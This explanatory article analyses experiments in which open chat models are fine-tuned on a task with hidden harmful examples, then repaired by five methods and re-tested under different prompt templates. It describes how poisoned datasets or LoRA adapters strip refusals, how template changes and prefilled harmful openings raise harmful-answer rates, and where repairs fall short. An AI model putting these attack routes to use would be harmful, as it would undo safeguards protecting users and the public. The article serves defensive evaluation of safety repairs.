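# Why repaired language models can turn harmful again when the system prompt changes

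## Fine-tuning, repair and the system prompt

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo those refusals. Safety realignment, or repair, changes the model's internals so that it refuses again. A repair may work only in the setting where it was tested. The most important parts of that setting are the system prompt and the chat template. The *system prompt* is text placed before the conversation, with instructions for how the model should behave. The *chat template* is the fixed pattern of markers and text into which software inserts the system prompt, the user's message and the reply before the model reads them.

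In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, to write SQL database queries. The training data also taught it to comply with dangerous requests. They then repaired the model and gave it the same 700 harmful requests under two templates. It answered 2.4% of them harmfully under its own chat template and 19.7% under a minimal template.

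### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*; Llama-2-7B has about seven billion. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters per token for English. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. Refusals are generated the same way. After a harmful request, a safe model gives most of the probability to the opening words of a refusal, then generates the rest as a continuation of them.

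Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with responses. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(R_i \mid I_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $I_i$ for the $i$-th instruction and $R_i$ for the response that goes with it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the responses in the data. An attacker supplies responses that comply with harmful requests. A repairer can run the same procedure with refusals instead.

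In practice, $I_i$ is everything before the response, including the markers and any system prompt. If every harmful request in the training data uses the same format, the training directly shapes behaviour only in that format. The model's behaviour in other formats depends on how far the training generalises, which the formula does not constrain.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computation for models with tens of billions of weights. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains the usual alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place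 of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and $r$ is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. The result is an *adapter*, a small file that people can share on its own and that anyone with the original model can merge into it.

### One request in three formats

A chat model receives the developer's instructions and the user's question in a single string of text. Software builds that string from a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), by following a template. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, explains in its *Chat templates* documentation that all language models "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained for chat.

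The patterns below use the example request "How long should I boil an egg?" They follow the patterns that *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used for Llama 2, with the markers described in words and a harmless system prompt filled in.

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Minimal template | Question: How long should I boil an egg? Answer: |
| Chat template | *(marker that opens the user's message)* Question: How long should I boil an egg? *(marker that closes it)* |
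| Chat template with a system prompt | *(marker that opens the user's message)* *(marker that opens the system prompt)* Reply in one sentence. *(marker that closes the system prompt)* Question: How long should I boil an egg? *(marker that closes the user's message)* |

Replacing or deleting an instruction such as "Reply in one sentence" changes the system prompt but leaves the markers around the user's message in place. Switching from the chat template to the minimal one removes the signals that the model is in a conversation.

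Changing the template and adding a system prompt can have very different effects. Lyu and colleagues tested models that they had not yet fine-tuned on 400 direct harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score on a five-point scale. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 11.75% of the requests harmfully under the minimal template, 2.75% under the chat template, and none when the chat template also included the safety-minded system prompt that Meta recommended. Most of the drop for Llama 2 therefore came from the template. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral AI, went from 55.75% to 50% with the change of template and then to 4.5% with the system prompt, which accounted for nearly 90% of the drop.

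Papers often treat changing the template's markers and changing the system prompt as the same operation. Lyu and colleagues count the safety prompt as part of the "prompt template", so a change of template in their experiments may change the markers, the system prompt, or both. Guo and colleagues describe switching from the model's own chat template to the minimal one as rewriting the system prompt. Gong and colleagues define system-prompt modification more narrowly, as removing the default text or replacing it with malicious text. The 19.7% in the opening case therefore mainly measures the effect of changing the template, and it is weaker evidence about a user who can edit the system prompt but not the markers.

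"The model's own chat template" means something different for each of the three models in Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The system prompt is optional in the Llama 2 format, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. If the user supplies no system prompt, Qwen2.5's template adds a default sentence telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant, so switching to a bare template can remove both the markers and a system prompt. Gemma 2 has no system role and so, strictly, no system prompt to rewrite. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* directs developers to put system-level instructions in the user's first message.

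Prompt formats also change when nobody is attacking the model. Meta included a default safety prompt in Llama 2's official code and later removed it, which Lyu and colleagues describe as trading safety for helpfulness. The weights stayed the same, but anyone who relied on the default was now running the model without the safety prompt. New versions of a model family can also change the format. Qwen3 dropped the default system prompt that Qwen2.5 had, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, and Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces new markers and a system role.

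### How a firm acquires a harmful model

Guo and colleagues study a supply-chain attack. A firm wants a model that writes SQL, so it uses a dataset or a ready-made adapter it found for the purpose. The training data contain SQL examples, but also harmful requests with compliant answers, so the model learns both to write SQL and to comply with harmful requests.

The firm has little reason to notice the loss of safety if it checks only how well the model does its task. In the experiment, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat produced none of the SQL test queries exactly as required. After training on the SQL data together with 1,500 harmful examples, it got 61% of them exactly right, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.7% to 62.1%, both under the model's own chat template. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which deals with companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model, makes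 the general point that task performance is no evidence that the safety behaviour has survived.

Adapters make this easier. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often merge and deploy one after a quick check at most. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LoRA weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour, and that a malicious adapter will attract users if it still performs its useful task.

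The attacker also doesn't need much data. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with LoRA on harmful examples from 13 categories. Thirteen examples, one per category, were enough to markedly raise the rate of unsafe answers in every model except Gemma 2. That many harmful examples would be easy to miss in a dataset of several thousand SQL queries.

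A firm that suspects a problem could discard the model, but it would lose the skill it wanted. The alternative is to repair the model, usually with incomplete knowledge of the attack. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) assumes that the defender has both the original and the compromised model but not the attack data. The defender can therefore compute exactly how the weights changed, without knowing which examples changed them. In Guo and colleagues' set-up, the defender also doesn't know the format in which the attacker trained the harmful behavior.

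*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples restored refusals in models that had lost them through fine-tuning on 5,000 benign samples, with little effect on general ability. Those models had not been taught to give harmful answers, however. Zhang and colleagues, who repaired models after deliberate attacks, describe the recovery as partial and often accompanied by a slight loss of general ability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that a fixed piece of text at the start of the reply or prompt could bring back some of the refusals without any change to the weights. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the model needs in order to refuse. It also means that a few words of context can change a model's safety considerably, presumably in either direction.

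### What an acceptance test measures

These experiments involve three versions of a model. The *original model* is safe, the *attacked model* is the original after harmful fine-tuning, and the *repaired model* is the attacked model after realignment. The attacker fine-tunes the model with an *attack template*, the defender repairs it with a *repair template*, and the evaluator tests it with a *test template*. Guo and colleagues draw all three templates from the same set of prompt formats: RAW, a minimal template; SELF, the model's own chat template; and ATTACK, a template devised by the attacker. The defender does not know which format the attacker used and has to choose RAW or SELF.

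The usual measure of harm is the *attack success rate*, or ASR, the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers often quote it as a property of the model, but it belongs to a model $M$ and a test template $T$ together:

$$\text{ASR}(M, T) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of harmful answers that } M \text{ gives under } T}{\text{number of harmful test requests}}$$

The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the requests and on the judge. Guo and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to decide which answers were harmful, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues.

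An *acceptance test* is the safety evaluation that a repaired model has to pass before anyone uses it. It is natural to test under the repair template, since the firm probably means to deploy the model with it too. In the opening case, the attack, repair and test templates were all SELF, and the model's ASR of 2.4% would pass most reasonable thresholds. The ASR of 19.7% appears only when the test template is changed to RAW. The difference of 17.3 points is the *rebound*.

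Guo and colleagues draw two conclusions from results like these. The first is that an acceptance test that uses a single template overstates how safe the repaired model is. This seems hard to dispute as a statement about the model under all formats, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether anyone outside the firm can change the format the model receives.

The second, stronger conclusion is that today's repairs are a "prompt-conditional fix" and that the safety is not durably in the weights. The sensible reading is that the repaired weights produce refusals in some prompt formats and not in others, so the safety lasts only while the prompt keeps a format that produces them. Taken literally, the claim about the weights is odd, because the repair consisted of changing the weights, and they did not change again between the two tests.

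But the original model had the same weakness. Before any attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 1.7% under SELF and 18.6% under RAW, a gap of 16.9 points. The repaired model is about one point worse than the original under each template. Even a perfect restoration of the original would have shown nearly the same rebound, so we cannot conclude from the rebound alone that the repair failed to reach the weights. Testing that requires comparing the repaired model with the original under each template.

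## How five repair methods work

Guo and colleagues compared their own repair method with four earlier ones. All five take the original model as the standard of safe behaviour, but they use it differently. Rollback copies some of the original's weights, while RESTA estimates which way to shift all the weights. Soft-SFT keeps the opening words of replies close to the original's. SSRD copies the original's internal response to harmful requests, and routed distillation (ROPD) copies its output probabilities.

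A defender who restored every weight would get back the original model, which refuses harmful requests in every prompt format, but would lose the SQL skill. Each method therefore tries to restore only the part of the original that matters for safety. To find that part, the defender has to run or train a model on harmful requests in some prompt format, so the repair can depend on that format.

### Rollback: copying selected weights back

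In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) copy a small share of the weights from the original model into the attacked one. The defender needs both models and, by default, 256 harmful requests, but not answers to them.

Yang and colleagues choose the weights using what they call the *harmful direction*. A language model processes its input in successive layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. Yang and colleagues run a model on the harmful requests, record the hidden state of each prompt's last token at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and average the results. The averages for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and its fine-tuned versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

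The algorithm then looks for weights that would close this gap. For each weight it computes a gradient $g$, which gives the effect on the gap of a small increase in that weight. A weight is a candidate if

$$g \times (w_a - w_0) > 0$$

where $w_a$ is its value in the attacked model and $w_0$ its value in the original. The condition holds when the adjustment that narrows the gap also moves the weight towards its original value. The algorithm restores the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, recomputes everything, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

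Guo and colleagues use "rollback" for the whole method, but Yang and colleagues use it for an optional step that undoes a fifth of each round's restorations to protect the task skill. The algorithm uses this step only if the first five rounds reduce task performance by more than 5%, which happened for 9 of the 125 fine-tuned models in their evaluation. Across all 125, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%.

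Yang and colleagues also tested how much the direction depends on the number, categories and source of the requests, but reported no test that varied the prompt format. The direction hardly changed. For Llama-2-7B, 16 requests gave nearly the same direction as the full 256, with a similarity of 0.98. The method therefore needs few requests, but this result also suggests that the average mostly reflects what the prompts have in common. That includes any template they share, and the last token is often part of the template instead of the request. In the original Llama-2-7B, even harmless prompts gave a direction with a similarity of 0.87 to the harmful one, so a good part of the "harmful direction" cannot be about harm.

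They probably used a chat format. Their original Llama-2-7B answered none of 700 test questions harmfully, which is close to the 1.7% that Guo and colleagues measured under the model's own chat template and far from the 18.6% under the minimal one. This evidence is only suggestive because the two teams used different judges.

If the attacker trained the harmful behavior under a different format from the one used in the repair, the weights with the largest gradients during the repair may not be the ones that matter under the attacker's format. The method also leaves in place any harmful change in the last third of the layers. It never restores weights there because the direction is measured before those layers, so they have no effect on it.

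### RESTA: adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repair a model by addition. They start from the original weights $\theta_0$ and deliberately fine-tune a copy on harmful questions with compliant answers, which gives an unsafe copy $\theta_u$. The *safety vector* is the difference between the two:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_0 - \theta_u$$

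The defender then adds a fraction $\gamma$ of this vector to the attacked weights $\theta_a$:

$$\theta_r = \theta_a + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose one weight is 0.80 in the original model and 0.60 in the unsafe copy, so its entry in the safety vector is 0.20. If the same weight is 0.65 in the attacked model, the repair raises it to 0.75 with $\gamma = 0.5$, the authors' setting.

The unsafe copy keeps its general usefulness and loses mainly the refusals, so subtracting its weights leaves mainly what the model learned about safety. Subtracting the weights of the raw pre-trained model, which has not yet been taught to refuse, would leave helpfulness in the difference too, because the training that turns a raw model into a chat model teaches both.

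The reasoning behind the method is that fine-tuning adds two things to the original weights, a useful shift $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and an unwanted step of size $\lambda$ against the safety vector. The repaired model is then

$$\theta_r = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$, the harm cancels exactly and the skill remains. The defender doesn't know $\lambda$, so the step will probably be somewhat too large or too small. An error in direction would be worse, because the harm cancels only if the attacker's harmful training moved the weights along the same line as the defender's. The defender makes the unsafe copy under one format, and if the attacker used another, the two shifts may point in different directions. Adding more of the vector then won't remove the rest of the harm, and it may damage the skill.

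Bhardwaj and colleagues built their vector from 100 harmful question-answer pairs and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat models fine-tuned on five ordinary datasets, covering three languages, code and mathematics. On their own set of 550 harmful questions, the average rate of unsafe answers after LoRA fine-tuning fell from 33.6% to 13.2%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. An optional step, which randomly deletes 30% of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest to compensate before adding the vector, lowered the rate to 12.2%. The repair worked better after full fine-tuning, where the rate fell from 22.2% to 4.7% without the optional step.

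None of those models had gone through a deliberate attack. When Yang and colleagues applied RESTA with its published settings to a Llama-2-7B model trained on SQL and 1,500 harmful examples, the harmful rate fell only from 59.6% to 56.4%. After they trained the unsafe copy for longer, with larger batches, and let the training change more parts of the model, the rate dropped to 0.3%. A poor result for RESTA may therefore reflect a weak vector more than a flawed idea, and any comparison that includes RESTA depends heavily on the settings.

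### Soft-SFT and shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced Soft-SFT in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Their main claim is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call *shallow safety alignment*.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the raw pre-trained Llama-2-7B to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The raw model could already continue a refusal, because such sentences continue that way in ordinary text, but it lacked the tendency to start one.

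They also measured how much the safe model's predictions differ from the raw model's at each token of a harmful answer. They used the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. So if a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, little stops the model from continuing. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chance that safe models would complete it rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more.

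Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

The paper describes two remedies. The first makes alignment deeper by training the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The second, soft-SFT, changes the loss used in later fine-tuning so that the probabilities of the opening tokens cannot move far from those of the safe model, while later tokens are freer to change. Developers apply it while teaching the model a new skill, so that the refusals survive the training. Soft-SFT therefore protects a safe model, and Yang and colleagues also classify it as protection.

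Guo and colleagues instead list soft-SFT among the repairs and describe it as deepening safety beyond the first tokens, which fits the other remedy better. If soft-SFT is used as a repair with the attacked model as the reference, the loss will preserve the harmful openings that the defender wants to change. The defender could use the original model as the reference, but would still need training data that push the replies back towards refusal. Poor results for soft-SFT in a repair contest are therefore weak evidence of how well it serves its intended purpose.

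This method depends on format because the probabilities it holds in place are conditional on the prompt, and the training prompts all use the developer's format.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training schedule that also deepens alignment. On average across three models, suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for a standard form of preference training. This should help when a reply has started badly. It may not help when the prompt format changes, because a model can have deep refusals in one format and weak ones in another.

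### SSRD: matching internal representations

Gong and colleagues propose a repair that uses no responses at all, safe or harmful. Self-supervised Representation Defense (SSRD) needs the original model, the attacked model and 50 harmful instructions. For each instruction $i$, let $e_{0,i}$ be the hidden state of the last token at the original model's final layer, and $e_i$ the same quantity in the model under repair. Training a LoRA adapter then minimises

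$$L_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert e_i - e_{0,i} \rVert_1$$

where $n$ is 50 and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The last token's final hidden state determines the first token of the reply. If shallow alignment is right, this is a sensible place to intervene, since a good first token brings most of a refusal with it.

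On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair lowered the ASR from 90% to 0% after a LoRA attack with ten harmful examples, but only from 86% to 26% after one with 100. The test had only 50 questions, so each one changes the ASR by two percentage points. Gong and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 requests with safe responses, which left the ASR at 64% after the ten-example attack. This may have been a weak comparison, since the same fine-tuning raised the ASR from 42% to about 67% in another case.

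They then ran three rounds of attack and repair on each of three models, using ten harmful examples for each attack. The attacks gradually became less effective, and SSRD kept bringing the ASR back down in most cases. The exception was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 64% before any attack. Gong and colleagues attributed the failure to its weak original alignment. SSRD copies the original model's response to harmful requests, so it helps little when the original often complies with them. In the single-round tests, a ten-example LoRA attack raised Mistral's ASR to 80%, and after SSRD it averaged 80.7%.

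These rounds repeated the attack on the weights but did not vary the template. The harmfulness tests used no system prompt, and SSRD is intended for companies that keep their models on their own servers, where the attacker is assumed to be unable to edit the system prompt. It would therefore be unfair to count a rebound under a new template as a failure to do what was promised. But SSRD depends on the format as directly as rollback does. It matches one hidden state per prompt, at the token where the template ends and the reply begins, and a different template puts a different token there.

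The loss also has no term for harmless requests, so it does not directly protect the skill. The method relies on the change being small to preserve the skill.

### ROPD: two teachers

Guo and colleagues propose Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD). *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher gives a probability for every token at each position, rather than the one correct token that a written refusal gives, so the student also learns which other refusals would have been reasonable.

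ROPD uses two teachers and changes the weights of neither. The original model teaches safety, and the attacked model, which can write SQL, teaches the task. The student begins as a copy of the attacked model. The training data mix task examples with harmful requests, and every example carries a label for its source, which decides the teacher. At position $t$ of example $x$ the target probabilities are

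$$q_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a task example} \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful request} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text before that position, including the template. The attacked model therefore never acts as the teacher on a harmful request, and the original, which can't write the SQL, never acts as the teacher on a task example. The defender puts all the examples into the repair template.

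A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the loss compares only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens one by one. It adds up all the others into a single "tail". Let $p_t$ stand for the student's probabilities, and let $q_{\text{tail}}$ and $p_{\text{tail}}$ be the total probability that the teacher and the student give to the tail. The loss at one position is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } K} q_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)} + q_{\text{tail}}\ln\frac{q_{\text{tail}}}{p_{\text{tail}}}$$

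Training minimises the average of this over all positions and examples. The teacher ablation used $K = 50$. Here is an invented example with $K = 2$, for the first token of a reply to a harmful request:

| Next token | Teacher | Student before repair | Student after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "Sorry" | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| All other tokens | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| **Loss** | | **1.87** | **0.04** |

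With natural logarithms, the loss before the repair is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + 0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.05} + 0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.85} \approx 1.98 + 0.01 - 0.12 = 1.87$$

Almost all of it comes from the token "I", which the teacher strongly favours and the student does not. The tail term ensures that an exact match on all three rows gives the lowest possible loss. Without it, a student that gave 0.9375 to "I", 0.0625 to "Sorry" and nothing to any other token would have a loss of about −0.04, lower than the zero for matching the teacher exactly. Training would then push the student to be more certain than its teacher.

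#### The name and the algorithm

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own replies and a teacher model corrects them token by token, so the student trains on situations it actually gets into. Erichson and Dong (2026) apply this method to safety in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, with extra safety context in its prompt, and it provides the target probabilities. They report a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than with fixed training texts, by as much as 8.85 points for one small model.

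The algorithm Guo and colleagues published has no such step. It draws a batch of examples from the training data, computes the loss at every token and updates the student, so despite its name, the method is distillation on fixed text.

The difference could matter because of shallow alignment. On a fixed text, the safety teacher has to predict each token from the tokens before it in the data. This works well if the harmful requests are followed by refusals. If they are followed by harmful answers, the teacher may refuse at the first token, but a few tokens later it is predicting how a harmful answer continues, and Qi and colleagues found that safe models often continue such answers. The later positions would then teach the student little about refusing, and might even reinforce harmful answers. Guo and colleagues describe this part of the data only as harmful prompts from a safety dataset.

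#### What the task teacher contributes

To find out what each teacher does, Guo and colleagues attacked and repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat in the RAW format and compared three versions of the ROPD repair. Under RAW, the attacked model got 60.3% of SQL queries exactly right, and the standard repair got 60.7%. The score was 56.3% without the task teacher and its data, and 69.2% when a clean model trained only on SQL data replaced the attacked model as task teacher. Under SELF, the three versions scored 61.7%, 53.6% and 66.7%. Their attack success rates differed by only a few points.

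The task teacher helps the student keep the skill, adding about four points under one format and eight under the other. But the student keeps most of it without that teacher, presumably because the student starts as a copy of a model that already has the skill.

A defender who has clean SQL data and the original model could train that model on the data and discard the attacked one. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SQL data without any harmful examples, it got 78.9% of queries right and its harmful rate stayed at zero. ROPD also needs some task data, so it makes most sense when the defender has too little clean data to teach the skill from scratch. About 1,250 task examples were enough for the standard version of the repair.

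### What the repairs cost

Guo and colleagues timed all five methods on Gemma-2-9B, which they had attacked while training it to turn English into shell commands.

| Method | Examples used | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| SSRD | 50 | 4.5 |
| RESTA | 1,500 | 12.1 |
| Soft-SFT | 6,500 | 13.1 |
| ROPD | 1,500 | 15.7 |
| Rollback | 512 | 117.9 |

Rollback is slow because its search for weights ran on the computer's main processor instead of the graphics card. Yang and colleagues moved the search to the graphics card, which cut the time for a 7-billion-weight model from 80 to 47 minutes. Any of these times would be acceptable to a firm that repairs a model once, so the requirements for data and access are more likely to determine which method it chooses. SSRD needs no task data, while ROPD needs task examples and must run two teacher models during training.

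Guo and colleagues say they kept each method's original set-up, but the RESTA row shows 1,500 examples, while RESTA's inventors used 100 harmful pairs.

More data did not always make ROPD safer. With the attack, repair and test all under SELF, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 17.6% after a repair with 512 examples, 2.4% with 1,500, 9.3% with 3,250 and 1.8% with 6,500. According to the paper, extra data beyond 1,500 examples mainly improves task performance. The rise to 9.3% doesn't fit this account well and may be variation between training runs. If so, differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

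### Are the original model's refusals independent of format?

Guo and colleagues expect ROPD to depend less on the template than the other methods do. They argue that the original model's refusals are "largely a property of its output distribution" rather than of any particular template, so a student model that learns this distribution should also refuse in other templates. They contrast this with rollback and RESTA, which estimate their safety signal from harmful behaviour in one template.

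There is a problem with the argument as stated. A language model has a separate output distribution for each prompt, template included. What the argument needs is that these distributions are similar across formats, at least in how much probability they give to refusals. The authors' own measurements of the original models, before any attack, let us check. These are the ASRs in percent:

| Original model | RAW | SELF | ATTACK |
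|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 18.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.6 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.7 | 2.4 | 49.9 |

The gap between RAW and SELF seen earlier for Llama 2 also appears in the other two models. Gemma 2 looks the most robust of the three under RAW and SELF alone, but it answered half of the requests harmfully under the attacker's template, with no change to its weights. "Largely" is still defensible for Llama 2, which gave no harmful answer to over 80% of requests even under RAW. But a security argument depends on the requests that do get harmful answers, and their number changes a great deal with the format.

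Other evidence suggests that the template's markers help models refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined how clearly models' hidden states indicate that a request is harmful. The signal was much clearer at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the reply, and it became clear again when the researchers inserted the opening tokens partway through a reply. A minimal template has no such tokens. The finding fits the higher ASRs under RAW, but it doesn't prove that models refuse less without these tokens.

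ROPD also queries the safety teacher only under the repair template, so the student learns nothing about how the teacher behaves in other formats. If the repair template is RAW, the Llama 2 teacher itself gives harmful answers to 18.6% of requests. When the attack used RAW, the repaired model's ASR was 20.1% after a RAW repair and 2.1% after a SELF repair, each tested under its own repair template. Both rates are close to the teacher's in the same format. SSRD likewise copies the original model's responses to harmful prompts in only one format.

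ROPD may also do better because probabilities over many tokens carry more information than a single direction or hidden state, and because the task examples discourage crude changes to the weights. Guo and colleagues add that its training loss stayed one to two orders of magnitude below those of the other methods, which they think suggests a gentle edit. They acknowledge that the losses are defined differently and so aren't directly comparable. A gentle edit is good for the SQL skill, but could also leave more of the attack in place in formats that the repair didn't cover, because the student starts from the attacked model.

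## What happened when repaired models were tested under other templates

The opening case, in which a repaired Llama 2 went from 2.4% harmful answers to 19.7% when the template changed, comes from a larger experiment. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on three tasks: writing SQL queries, summarising chat conversations, and turning English into shell commands. They mixed 1,500 harmful examples into the training data, repaired the attacked models with each of the five methods, and tested the repaired models on 700 harmful requests absent from the training data.

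The harmful examples and the test requests both came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers, and ROPD's repair data used BeaverTails requests too. *BeaverTails* (2023) labels the questions and answers with 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the collection's own evaluation set as 700 unsafe prompts across those categories, so Guo and colleagues probably used this set for their tests. The experiment therefore varies the prompt format while the kind of request stays much the same. This makes the effect of the format easier to see, but it doesn't show how well the repairs hold for other kinds of harmful request.

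On the SQL task, the attack success rate under the attack template ended up between 60% and 65% for all three models and all three attack templates.

In most of the experiment, Guo and colleagues tested each repaired model only under its repair template. They ran the full cross-template comparison of the five methods only on Llama 2 trained on SQL, with both the attack and the repair under SELF. They call the resulting rebound "universal", but the evidence for this is five repairs of a single attack.

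### Five repaired models under three templates

The table gives the ASR and the percentage of SQL queries that each model got exactly right. Before the repairs, the attacked model had an ASR of 62.1% and an SQL score of 61.1% under SELF.

| Model | ASR, SELF | ASR, RAW | ASR, ATTACK | SQL, SELF | SQL, RAW | SQL, ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
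| ROPD | 2.4 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| SSRD | 3.1 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| RESTA | 6.3 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 60.0 | 35.1 | 58.4 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 35.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rollback | 30.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 56.3 |

All five repaired models gave more harmful answers under RAW than under SELF. The rollback model still answered 30.9% of harmful requests under SELF and would fail any sensible acceptance test, so the paper's claim that every method "looks repaired" under SELF is hard to accept for rollback. At most four of the five models could therefore pass such a test and then turn harmful.

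Under ATTACK, all five had a lower ASR than under SELF. Rollback fell from 30.9% to 2.3%. Changing the format is therefore not harmful in itself, and for Llama 2, ATTACK was the safest of the three templates. The attacker had used SELF in this case, so ATTACK was a format that had not appeared in the attack or the repair. The result still weakens the general claim that a user can bring the harm back by rewriting the prompt, because one of the two rewrites lowered the ASR.

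The repaired models also scored lower on SQL outside the repair template. ROPD kept nearly all of the skill under RAW, while the others lost between 20% and 100% of their SELF score. The attacked model almost certainly had the skill under RAW too, since ROPD started from that model and trained only under SELF. If so, the other repairs damaged the skill under a template they never trained on, and a firm that tested only under SELF would have missed the damage.

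Under exact match, a correct query with a sentence of explanation around it presumably counts as wrong, which may be why the original model scores zero. Soft-SFT's score of 0.1% under RAW could therefore mean that the model no longer writes SQL, or only that it no longer writes it in the required form.

### Subtracting the original model's rate

The paper lists the original Llama 2's 18.6% under RAW in its main table, but leaves it out of the cross-template table and out of the conclusion that it draws there. To see what is left of the attack after a repair, we can calculate the *excess ASR*:

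$$\text{excess ASR} = \text{ASR}(M_{\text{repaired}}, T) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{original}}, T)$$

where both models face the same test template $T$. The numbers below are calculations from the paper's tables, in percentage points. The last column is an approximate 95% interval for the excess under RAW.

| Method | Rebound, SELF to RAW | Excess, SELF | Excess, RAW | Interval, RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
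| ROPD | 17.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −3.0 to 5.2 |
| SSRD | 19.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −0.5 to 7.9 |
| RESTA | 17.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.2 to 9.8 |
| Soft-SFT | 30.1 | 4.6 | 17.8 | 13.2 to 22.4 |
| Rollback | 11.4 | 29.2 | 23.7 | 19.0 to 28.4 |

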